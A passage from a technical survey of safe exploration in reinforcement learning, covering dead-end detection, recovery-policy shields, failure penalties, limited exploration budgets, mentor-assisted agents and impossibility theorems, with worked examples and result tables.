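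Like the dead-end detectors trained on hospital records, CoLaP learns from recordings that already contain failures. In the task with the wide danger zone, the arm broke in more than 3,000 of the 15,000 recorded episodes (21.6%). CoLaP needs no labels to learn that a broken arm stays broken, but its training uses the simulator's record of positions to pick out moments near the danger, which would otherwise be rare.

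### Whether embeddings separate irreversible steps

CoLaP adds its time estimate to a finished world model. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, builds direction into the embedding itself. The distance from x to y adds up only the coordinates in which y is larger:

d(x → y) = Σ_i max(0, y_i − x_i)

Suppose an upright cup has the embedding (0, 3) and a tipped cup has (1, 0). The distance from upright to tipped is 1, and the distance back is 3. Each training pair consists of a recorded image and a later one from the same episode. The network is trained to make the distance from the first image to its own later image shorter than the distances to later images from other pairs. In the recordings, upright cups tip over but tipped cups never become upright again, so training shortens the distance from upright to tipped and lengthens the distance back. Hu uses the distance back as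 a measure of danger.

The table compares this method, Sense, with LeWorldModel on four small simulated tasks. The danger score is the chance that a random irreversible step ranks as more dangerous than a random reversible one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns give the failure rate at the longest goal distance Hu tested.

| Task | Danger score, LeWorldModel | Danger score, Sense | Planning failures, three other methods | Planning failures, Sense |
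|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard push can tip a cup | 0.58 | 1.00 | 38–52% | 0% |
| The agent can walk off a cliff | 0.45 | 1.00 | 41–76% | 1% |
| A box can get stuck against a wall | 0.59 | 1.00 | 29–68% | 4% |
| A pole can fall over | 0.39 | 0.95 | 49–65% | 33% |

Wrong predictions don't explain the other methods' failures. LeWorldModel still failed in 42% of cliff trials and 54% of cup trials when Hu replaced its predictions with the true physics. It had succeeded in at least 96% of trials on every task when the goal was only three steps away, so a test with nearby goals would have missed the problem.

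LeWorldModel's embeddings must distinguish a fallen agent from a safe one, despite the model's low danger scores. Chowdhury and colleagues trained their time estimate on these embeddings, and it made their planner avoid falls. Hu based the danger scores on the length of each step, because LeWorldModel's distance is the same in both directions, but the plain distance between embeddings is a poor guide to danger.

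Hu's planner adds the distances to the goal and back, and this sum is symmetric. That doesn't contradict the proof above, which assumes that a single step has a length of at most 1, because a round trip that includes getting out of a fall is much longer. Direction still matters during training. When Hu trained the network with a symmetric distance instead, 33% of the cup-task trials with the farthest goals ended with a tipped cup, compared with none for Sense.

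A state isn't necessarily a dead end just because the way back from it is long. In the box task, Hu counts a push as irreversible whenever it leaves the box with fewer reachable squares, but a push against a wall is harmless if the box's destination lies along that wall. An agent can also recognise danger and still fail to avoid it. Sense had a danger score of 0.95 but let the pole fall in 22% of trials with the farthest goals.

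### A penalty derived from the time to failure

An earlier method, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), adds a penalty for failure to the reward. In one example, a car is already going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. An engineer can list failures such as this collision, but identifying the doomed states that lead to them requires knowing how the car moves. Thomas and colleagues assume that actions have deterministic results and that failure follows within H steps of entering a doomed state. They then calculate how large the penalty must be to make every doomed path worse than any safe one.

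After a failure, the agent receives −C at every step forever. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

1. A doomed path earns at most r_max for H steps, then −C. Its value is at most (r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ).
2. A safe path earns at least r_min at every step, so its value is at least r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The second value is larger than the first whenever C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

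With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough if failure comes within 10 steps. The required penalty rises to 1.73 for 100 steps and 151 for 500 steps. To set it, the designer needs only the range of the rewards and an upper limit on the time to failure, whereas Kolobov and colleagues had to guess a penalty for dead ends by inspecting the problem.

The agent learns its policy partly from imagined 10-step attempts, which several neural networks predict. Thomas and colleagues prove that the agent chooses safe actions if its model gives a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, the agent plans for the worst of them, and some action still looks good enough. The proof doesn't cover the program they tested, which averages over the predictions instead because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

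The paper also sketches an extension to random outcomes, meant to make every action with a risk of p or more worth less than any action with a lower risk. With rewards between 0 and 1, a large enough penalty exists only if qγ^H is greater than p, where q is the minimum chance that the riskier action causes a failure within H steps. But the paper notes that q is never greater than p, so no penalty is large enough, and the method offers no guarantee against random failures such as a puncture.

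In tests with four simulated walking robots, the method had a fraction of the failures of earlier safety methods that learned without a model, and its rewards were similar or higher. Thomas and colleagues show these results as curves, without totals. A larger penalty led to fewer failures but slower learning. The agent still fell during training because it had to collect data before it could predict well.

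### Shields with a recovery policy

A penalty changes the agent's objective, while a shield checks each action before it is executed and can replace it. In several methods from 2026, the replacement comes from a recovery policy. These methods differ in when the recovery policy takes over and what evidence supports it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simple controller that keeps a machine near a balanced position. The method requires this controller in advance, along with a region that the machine never leaves while the controller is in charge. Before each action, a shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. Gaussian processes give a range of possible states for each step. If all these ranges avoid danger and the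 last one lies inside the region, the agent may act; otherwise, the controller acts instead.

Each check allows a small risk, and the sum of these risks limits the risk of the whole run. REX-D's check provides no such limit. If each step is allowed a risk of 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%, provided the predictions are well calibrated.

At the end of training, the shielded agents had a measured safety probability of 1.000 in all ten test environments. Some violations occurred early in training, while the predictions were still poor, but Goodall and Belardinelli don't report how many in their main results. In the hardest environment, a one-legged robot had to hop forward. The shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward, because the region around its balanced position was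 too small for hopping.

*RECREG* (2026), by the same two researchers, covers rules about sequences of events. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps. Whether the submarine can still comply depends on how many steps have passed, which the current image may not show, so the program adds a small automaton to count them. The recovery policy learns to minimize the chance of ever breaking the rule, rather than being supplied in advance. The shield allows an action if the risk of breaking the rule is low enough, assuming that the recovery policy takes over afterwards.

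If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step. If the agent has to estimate them by counting, it must first try every action in every state a number of times proportional to

(H/ε)² × N × log(AN/δ)

where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε the tolerated error in the risk, N the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 states, 10 steps and an error of 0.01, the first two factors alone come to 100 million. Those trials include the fatal actions, so the guarantee arrives long after the agent needed it.

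For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli used DreamerV3, a neural world model, to simulate the agent's proposed action followed by the recovery policy's actions. The agent shielded this way scored higher than the alternatives and rarely broke the rules. Any guarantee depends on the world model's accuracy.

*SafeExplorer* uses a simpler trigger and has no certificate that its recovery policy can save the robot. The policy, trained beforehand to make the robot stand up from random positions, takes over whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a range chosen by the designer. This range widens during training. The agent imitates the recovery policy only when a recovery succeeds. On Ant, where recoveries often failed, versions that didn't filter out failed recoveries reached the target reward in at most two of ten runs, compared with all ten for the full method.

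This study does count falls during training. The table compares it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a recovery policy.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with *SafeExplorer* | Reduction | Reduction if training the recovery policy counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

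The last column is the fairer comparison for a robot that has no recovery policy yet. Judging from these figures, the Ant robot fell about 18,000 times while learning its recovery policy. With CPO, which limits the expected number of falls and has no recovery policy, it fell only 838 times but earned less than half the reward. A recovery policy is more worthwhile if the robot can reuse it for many tasks, but a bad one is worse than none. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the agent from learning its task.

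## Working within a small exploration budget

A simulated robot can fall 18,000 times while it learns to stand up, but a physical one has to learn from far less experience. It has three separate limits: every trial takes time and wears out the machine, every failure may break something, and every request for help takes up a teacher's time. A robot arm that stacks plastic cups may have only an afternoon for trials, though dropping a few cups does little harm. A rover on Mars has months for trials but must not get stranded even once.

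An agent can often manage with fewer trials, failures or requests for demonstrations if it accepts more of one of the others. Demonstrations can replace trials, as in Exploding Blocksworld, where an agent without a teacher needed about 250 more exploratory actions than agents that asked for six or seven demonstrations. Trials in a safe place can replace failures, as when a driver practises on roads with spare tyres at both ends. Failures can replace requests, as with Ng and Petrick's learner, which has no teacher and finds out what is dangerous by getting stranded.

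### Pooling experience across objects

The cheapest way to save trials is to count them per rule instead of per state, as in the first section. Lang, Toussaint and Kersting introduced such a count in their REX algorithm, and Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2015), in *V-MIN*, use it too:

k(s, a) = Σ_r |E(r)| × I(r = r_{s,a})

Here |E(r)| is the number of past experiences that rule r covers, and r_{s,a} is the rule that covers action a in state s. I is 1 when r and r_{s,a} are the same rule and 0 otherwise. Exactly one rule covers each action in each state, so the sum is the number of experiences that rule covers, whatever objects they involved. Once k reaches the exploration threshold ζ, the agent treats the action as known in that state.

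The Tireworld problem in the V-MIN experiments has 43 possible actions when specific places are substituted for the variables. Trying each action three times in a single state would take 129 trials. Martínez and colleagues count only six rules, so three experiences of each rule, or 18 in total, could be enough. Their learner came close to that total, needing 14 exploratory actions and 3.87 demonstrations on average. They also give theoretical estimates of 2.2 million samples for R-MAX and 4,000 for V-MIN. However, they calculated both estimates as if the 50 facts that can describe this problem were 50 states, when 50 facts can combine into 2⁵⁰ states, so the measured numbers are a better guide.

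Pooling experience misleads the agent when situations under the same rule differ. Suppose one road in ten is covered in broken glass and has a 90% chance of causing a puncture, while the other roads have a 5% chance. A learner that has driven on a few ordinary roads already treats the glass road as known. If its states record whether a road has glass, it can later split the driving rule in two, though each new rule then needs its own experiences. If they don't, the best it can learn is the average risk of 13.5%, which is too low for glass roads and too high for the others.

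### What a record without failures can show

The threshold also determines which dangers the agent is likely to miss. If an action fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per trial | Chance of no failure in 2 trials | Chance of no failure in 3 trials | Trials needed to bring this chance below 5% | Failures to expect in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
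| 35% | 42% | 27% | 7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 29 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 98% | 97% | 299 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 2,995 | 3.0 |

Raising the threshold from two to seven would require five more drives and make most Tireworld learners aware of punctures. It would barely help them detect a risk of 1%. The last column shows that an agent that completes all the trials should expect about three failures, however small the risk is. The agent can stop after the first failure, but it must be able to survive it.

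The same formula gives the largest risk consistent with n trials without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. Two clean drives rule out only risks above 78%, and three rule out only risks above 63%. "Known" therefore means that the agent has enough experience to start planning, and is only weak evidence of safety. A robot that will repeat an action 1,000 times needs a risk well below 0.1%, but ruling out even risks above 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials, about three times as many as the job itself.

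Pooling helps here too, because drives on 299 different roads count as 299 trials if the risk is the same on all of them. But the chance of missing a danger grows with the number of rules tested. If an agent tests 20 dangerous rules and has a 5% chance of missing the danger in each, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one danger.

### Discarding an action after its first failure

If an agent can survive failures, it can limit how many it needs in order to learn. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with a simple case in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of K actions and observes whether the action does damage. M of the actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action a does damage with probability μ_a. The other actions never do damage. *Exposure* is the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, whether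 or not damage follows.

The agent follows one rule: drop an action for good the first time it does damage. It never drops a safe action this way. An unsafe action lasts 1/μ_a tries on average before it does damage, so however long the agent continues,

expected exposure ≤ Σ 1/μ_a, summed over the unsafe actions

Suppose three actions have risks of 35%, 10% and 1%. The limit is 2.9 + 10 + 100, or about 113 tries. The agent suffers at most three failures in those tries, because each action can cause only one. The 1% action accounts for 100 of the 113 tries because its risk takes longest to detect.

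Castellano and colleagues also limit the time until the agent has found every unsafe action. If it chooses at random among the remaining actions and every unsafe one has a risk of at least μ_low, the expected number of choices is at most

(M + (K − M) ln(M + 1)) / μ_low

With ten actions in total, the example gives about 1,270 choices, or about 5,080 for 95% certainty. An agent that doesn't know μ_low can't tell when it has finished, because an action that has done no damage so far may still be unsafe.

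This rule is too strict when every action carries some risk. The agent would eventually drop them all, just as Ng and Petrick's failure buffer could rule out every road. Castellano and colleagues instead let the designer set a tolerable risk, and the agent drops an action only when a statistical test on its record indicates a higher risk. The test sometimes drops a safe action, and making this error less likely takes more tries. They extend the approach to tasks with many steps, where exposure also depends on how long damage takes to appear. They consider failures unavoidable for an agent that starts without a model.

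### When a demonstration is worth asking for

A teacher can supply what the trials missed, but an agent with a bad plan may not know that it should ask. REX-D asks only when it has no plan, while V-MIN also asks when no plan reaches its minimum value, Vmin. Rules below the exploration threshold carry the maximum reward, as in R-MAX, so the planner first explores any that it can reach. (The printed pseudocode gives the maximum reward to the known rules instead, which contradicts the text and would stop the method from working.)

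In the first section's example, a learner that knew about punctures but not about tyre changes valued the short route at 0.59 and the long one at 0.22. REX-D has a plan, so it keeps taking the short route. With Vmin set to 0.70, V-MIN asks the teacher instead, and the teacher sends the car along the long route, where the learner can see how to change a tyre. The learner then values the long route at 0.73, which is above Vmin, so it stops asking. But a learner that has never had a puncture values the short route at 0.90 and doesn't ask, so V-MIN can't prevent the first fatal puncture.

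With Vmin at 0.50, the learner would settle for the short road. At 0.80, no plan could reach it, and the teacher would have to declare every trip a failure at the start. Martínez and colleagues set Vmin slightly below the best possible value in their Tireworld test, which someone with a new task couldn't do. They suggest starting low and raising Vmin until the robot does the job well enough.

In 250 runs of Tireworld with a threshold of three, V-MIN always learned the safe route, while REX-D and REX missed it whenever they had no punctures in the first episodes. V-MIN used 3.87 demonstrations on average, about one more than REX-D's 2.65. In Exploding Blocksworld, where REX-D already did well, V-MIN used 7.08 demonstrations to REX-D's 5.67 and succeeded only slightly more often.

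A simulated table-clearing task shows what higher standards cost:

| Minimum value | Demonstrations per run |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.39 |
| 2.2 | 5.34 |
| 3.2 | 8.09 |
| 1.2, raised to 2.2 and then 3.2 | 8.18 |

Raising Vmin gradually required almost no extra demonstrations, so a cautious user loses little by starting low. Carrying a stack to the kitchen reduces the reward by 1, so each extra point of Vmin saves about one trip every time the robot clears the table. The first point took about four demonstrations and the second about three. That teaching is worthwhile for a robot in a canteen, but not for one that will do the job only twice. V-MIN requests demonstrations equally often in both cases because Vmin doesn't account for the teacher's time.

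The robot also requests fewer demonstrations when it keeps what it has already learned. Over three successive versions of the task, a learner that kept its knowledge asked for 8.68 demonstrations, while one that started from scratch each time asked for 16.6.

### Ten questions for a thousand steps

Teachers can also help after a failure by saying when it became irreversible. In PAINT, Xie and colleagues find that moment with the halving search described earlier, which needs about log₂ T labels for a record of T steps.

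Suppose a robot arm pushes an object out of reach at step 700 of 1,000. The person labels step 500 reversible and step 750 irreversible, so the object went out of reach after step 500 and no later than step 750. The search continues with steps 625, 687, 718, 702, 694, 698, 700 and 699. After ten labels in total, it has identified step 700 as the first irreversible step, and the program can fill in the other 990 labels by itself.

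Halving can find the start of a dead end because no reversible state can come after an irreversible one. This holds as long as nobody helps the robot partway through and "reversible" means only that some way back exists. Halving cannot find the start of a dangerous stretch, because risk can rise and then fall. For example, a car on a road without spares may have a 65% chance of getting home, then reach a place with spares and be safe again. Halving also magnifies mistakes. If the person wrongly called step 500 irreversible, the program would end up with 200 wrong labels.

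The table gives the number of labels that PAINT used during training in four simulated tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Labels with PAINT | Labels for a method that needs one at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with trenches | 3,260 | 200,000 |
| Moving a mug on a table | 1,021 | – |
| Inserting a peg | 2,083 | – |
| Two-legged runner that can flip over | 8,748 | 3 million |

Each maze episode lasted 500 steps, so 200,000 steps made 400 episodes. Each episode needed about eight labels, which matches the logarithmic estimate. The runner needed about 750 resets, as many as a version that received a correct label at every step.

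In the maze, the agent learned faster if it kept moving at random after it predicted that it was stuck. The failure had already happened, and the extra steps provided more examples of stuck states. Xie and colleagues note that providing thousands of labels is still a lot of work for a person. They also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them, which may delay the next request for help.

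### Language models that stop exploring too soon

An agent with a small budget can also fail by exploring too little. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models 36 to 60 queries to find the best solution in three simple search tasks, and told them to make the most of the budget. They compared the models with search programs a few lines long. In one task, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. With 48 queries, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 72% of the maximum on average, while the simple program reached 97%. GPT-5 did better with 36 queries, averaging 85%.

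The models tended to settle on an early good result and search near it. In another task they had to set 15 switches. Four of these mattered most but had no visible effect until all four were right, which a random setting achieves with a 1 in 16 chance. The simple program uses random settings for its first 24 queries, so it has only a 21% chance, (15/16)²⁴, of missing the combination in all of them. A model that changes one or two switches at a time may never find it. The chance of failing to detect a danger is calculated the same way.

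The third task has branches that look promising and then stop improving. The model can always go back and try another branch, so these branches aren't dead ends in themselves, but it can't recover the queries it used there. Once too few remain, it can no longer reach a good solution. Splitting 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 limits how many the model can lose in one branch, and this raised GPT-5's score on the task from 0.63 to 0.94. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting can't beat the best possible single run, so the gain shows how far the models were from using their budget well. GPT-5 gained much less on the hidden curve task, and its score fell slightly on the switches task.

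### Games in which losing costs moves

More recent agents have to explore under tighter conditions in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions. The agent has to work out what the actions do and how to win, and its score depends on how many actions it uses. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the score for a level as (h/a)², capped at 1.15, where h is the number of actions a person needs and a is the number the agent uses.

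An agent that loses can restart the level, but the restart counts as an action, as *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) explains. If a person needs 20 actions and an agent loses after 15, restarts and then wins in 20, the agent has used 36 actions and scores 31%. Some games also offer an undo action, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes the setting as having no way to rewind a step, which is true of the action budget in every game because an undo restores the board but uses another action.

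Before Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, executes a planned path, it checks whether an earlier attempt made exactly the same moves from the same board and lost. If so, it rejects the path without using any of its exploration budget. The check is very narrow, because changing one harmless move is enough to get past it. Ng and Petrick's entries, which keep only the relevant facts, would rule out far more paths.

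Sarbloh also predicts what each object is for and suggests a one-action test, such as stepping onto it. On games that Banwait had not used during development, the predictions were right between 6% and 50% of the time. Banwait's argument that a wrong prediction wastes at most one action holds for harmless objects, but a test that loses the game ends the whole attempt.

Rodionov's agent writes a program that simulates the game and tests its plans in it before playing. During play, it compares each new frame with the program's prediction and stops at the first difference. After a loss, it revises the program, which must reproduce everything the agent has observed, including in earlier attempts. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov found that a stronger model, gpt-5.6-sol,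 completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, without having to maintain a simulator. However, the model is newer than the games, and Rodionov did not test it on the hidden ones.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) directs exploration using counts much like those of REX. Its agent records what each action does to each type of object in each context, and prioritizes combinations it has rarely tried or that have had mixed results. With Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 2,000 actions per game, the agent scored 78.4%, compared with 58.2% without this guidance. In the nine games where the guided and unguided agents completed different numbers of levels, the guided agent discovered 920 distinct effects and the unguided one 449. Adding random exploration to the unguided agent made it perform worse.

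Low counts are enough in these games because nothing in them happens by chance. If the same action has two different results, the agent has overlooked some condition and can look for it. The agent's uncertainty about a combination falls to 1/(n + 1) after n identical results, so three identical results lower it to 0.25. If a road caused punctures at random on 35% of trips, the agent would still see no puncture in three trips more than a quarter of the time.

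## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

An agent that loses one of these games can restart, so a loss wastes only the moves it made. Without restarts, there may be no learning algorithm that can reliably get even the first choice right. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent chooses between two untried actions. One leads to a state with high reward and the other to a state with low reward, and the agent can never leave either state.

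Suppose Heaven pays 1 per step, Hell pays nothing, and the agent acts for T steps.

1. There are two possible worlds. In one, the first action leads to Heaven and the second to Hell. In the other, it is the other way round.
2. Before its first choice, the agent has observed nothing that differs between the two worlds.
3. It therefore chooses the first action with the same probability p in both.
4. It ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other.
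5. Hell costs it T − 1 in reward, because none of its later choices make any difference.

The two expected losses add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's expected loss is at least (T − 1)/2, or about 500 over 1,000 steps. No strategy has a smaller worst-case expected loss than tossing a coin. A faster computer would not help because the agent lacks information, whereas the difficulty of finding a δ-safe policy is computational.

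Refusing to choose doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third action keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that always takes it is safe but receives only half the reward it would get in Heaven. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out.

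### Assumptions that make the choice possible

Guaranteeing both safety and high reward requires an assumption that removes one of the premises. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three groups: errors can be undone, the agent has prior knowledge, or it can get help. The first group includes a less obvious version, in which errors are permanent but don't count against the agent after it makes them.

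| Assumption | What the agent can do in Heaven or Hell | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Errors can be undone | Try one action, return, try the other | The agent may be stuck after its first try |
| Past errors don't count | Try either action | The agent may be stuck, but the guarantee still holds |
| Someone has supplied prior knowledge | Rule out the bad action | The agent may rule out the good one |
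| A teacher can help | Ask before choosing | The agent may copy a fatal mistake |

Resetting the agent after each episode limits its total loss from dead ends. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an example in which an agent starts every episode with N possible actions, only one of them valid. Any other action leads to a "cemetery" state, where the agent gets no reward for the rest of the episode. If there are T episodes, each worth H, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least (H/4) × min(T, N) in the worst case. With ten actions and episodes worth 100, this lower bound reaches 250 after ten episodes. An agent that never repeats a fatal action loses at most 900, however many episodes follow. Without resets, it would lose all later rewards after its first wrong action.

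*Prior knowledge.* The methods that explore only where a way back is likely start from a safe set of states or a belief about the terrain. Other algorithms start with the exact safety rule or with one policy known to be safe.

A teacher may help the agent before or after the damage occurs. Xie and colleagues let a person rescue the agent once it is stuck, which in effect makes errors reversible. They also assume that the best policy stays among states the agent can travel between in both directions. The delivery truck from the section on diagnosis doesn't meet this condition, because it can't recover the fuel it uses on each drive.

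### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

An agent is called asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value still attainable from its current situation, so past errors don't count. Even an agent in Hell meets this standard. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to meet it in every possible environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

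The agent has a single life without resets. It may be in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including worlds with hidden facts and worlds where the rules suddenly change. Suppose it drives off the road 20 times and then never again, though it keeps getting the opportunity.

1. There is another world that behaves exactly like the real one until the 21st attempt, then pays the maximum reward forever.
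2. The agent never makes that attempt, so it observes the same things in both worlds and acts the same way.
3. In the second world, it therefore passes up the maximum reward at every opportunity and is not asymptotically optimal.
4. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every such world must keep driving off the road, with no limit on the number of attempts.
5. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

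The agent can avoid destruction only if its opportunities to destroy itself eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. This condition would not limit a chess program, but a person or an autopilot in it would have lost most of their ability to act.

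The theorem assumes that the real world doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever, because otherwise the agent in step 3 might have nothing to gain. The three known agents of this type that Cohen and colleagues discuss try everything even when this assumption fails. The theorem applies over unlimited time and doesn't give a date by which the agent will be destroyed. If the agent has to be optimal only on average over time, the theorem has the slightly weaker conclusion that destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

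The condition that matters most in practice is optimality in *every* computable world. A designer can drop it. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability, that sensibly stops exploring. One action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes and a 25% chance that it has already come. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth

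0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than the guaranteed 0.5, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never start giving reward. Trying again is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent has no reason to do it. The agent may be wrong, since the action could start giving reward at step 101, but it no longer has to try everything.

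A well-supported model also makes some exploration reasonably safe. A driver who has changed many tyres can, with little risk, learn how often punctures happen on an unfamiliar road with spares at both ends. This driver isn't prepared for a computable world in which spare tyres stop working tomorrow, but that risk seems acceptable if it means not having to drive off the road again and again.

This reply is strong against the theorem, but it makes safety depend on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. If the agent puts the chance that an action is fatal at one in a billion when it is really one in ten, it will take that action for a small gain. In *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, an online discussion of the paper, Wei Dai asked why designers shouldn't simply aim for Bayesian agents. Cohen answered that such an agent still has to trade learning against safety and may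 get the balance wrong. Cohen's advice is "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and he recommends letting a trusted person explore instead.

The paper's alternative, an agent called Mentee, follows this advice. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with traps in a fifth of its squares, using a mentor that avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents.

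Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the agent has no overall safety guarantee because it may still destroy itself while following a plan it believes is good. The proof also doesn't show how quickly Mentee's requests to its mentor become less frequent.

### Asking when the nearest example is far away

Plaut and colleagues give rates. Their agent acts for T steps without resets and may never see the same state twice. Each state is a list of n numbers. The agent can ask a mentor what to do in its current state, and it learns only from the answers, not from its own rewards.

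They measure the agent's performance by regret, the expected reward it loses compared with the mentor when both start from the same state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1. They want both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero.

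Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an agent with a mentor either keeps asking for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. This is because the mentor's policy may have no pattern that the agent could learn from a limited number of answers. The 2025 theorem therefore assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. For example, the class of policies of the form "brake above a certain speed" is simple enough if the speeds the agent encounters vary somewhat at random, but not if an adversary can choose each speed exactly.

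The theorem also needs an assumption called local generalization, which lets the agent reuse an answer in similar states. Let P(s, a) be the distribution of next states after action a in state s, and π(s) the mentor's action in s. Then for any two states s and s′,

‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

The left side is the most the probability of any result can change if the agent in s copies the mentor's answer for s′. If L is 0.5 and the states are 0.02 apart, copying raises the chance of a crash by at most one percentage point.

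Whether this holds depends on how one describes the states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two far apart. In Triangle Tireworld, it would have to place a stop with a spare tire far from one without, even if they are close on the map. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description, but it must be able to measure the distance to its nearest relevant example.

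At each step, a learner trained on the mentor's earlier answers proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If that state is further than a threshold ε from the current state, the agent asks for help. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a bend, with its speed measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05. The mentor has maintained the vehicle's speed when it was 0.30 and 0.36, and braked when it was 0.60.

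| Speed | Proposed action | Nearest example of that action | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Keep speed | 0.36 | 0.02 | Act |
| 0.50 | Keep speed | 0.36 | 0.14 | Ask |
| 0.62 | Keep speed | 0.36 | 0.26 | Ask |
| 0.62 | Brake | 0.60 | 0.02 | Act |

In the third row, the agent has a very close example, but the mentor braked there, so that example isn't evidence that keeping speed is safe. If the mentor has never taken the proposed action, the agent always asks. R-MAX, by contrast, treats an untried action as the most attractive.

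### From copying a teacher to earning reward

The proof builds the agent in three steps. Plaut and colleagues call these steps reductions because each one turns a problem into an easier one that the next step can solve. For example, with a million steps and a one-dimensional state, the theorem sets ε to 0.001 and the number of random checks, k, to about 31,600. This example assumes that L is 1.

1. *Learn from occasional answers.* Suppose some algorithm makes at most 5 errors in predicting the mentor if it hears the correct answer after every step. Now let it hear the answer only at randomly chosen steps, k times on average. Its expected number of errors rises by a factor of at most T/k, which is about 32, so it makes up to 158.
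2. *Ask in unfamiliar states.* With the distance rule, the agent acts on a wrong prediction only near an example of the same action. Each such error then adds at most L × ε = 0.001 to the chance of a catastrophe. The 158 errors together add at most 0.158.
3. *Turn safety into reward.* This step leaves the agent as it is and only proves something more about it. The expected regret is at most 158 for the errors themselves, plus T × 0.158 for the worse states they may lead to. The total is about 158,000, or 16% of the largest possible loss.

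The last step is surprising because avoiding catastrophe usually doesn't earn an agent any reward, just as a parked car avoids crashes without getting anywhere. But this agent never observes which results are catastrophic, so its behavior doesn't depend on how catastrophe is defined. The limit of 0.158 therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions based on the probability of moving into a given set of states. They conclude that the agent's chance of being in any such set stays close to the mentor's, so the agent can't lose much reward by being in the wrong states.

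The second step has to limit the total risk rather than the average, because small risks add up over many time steps.

### What the guarantee means over a million steps

In n dimensions, the theorem sets

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

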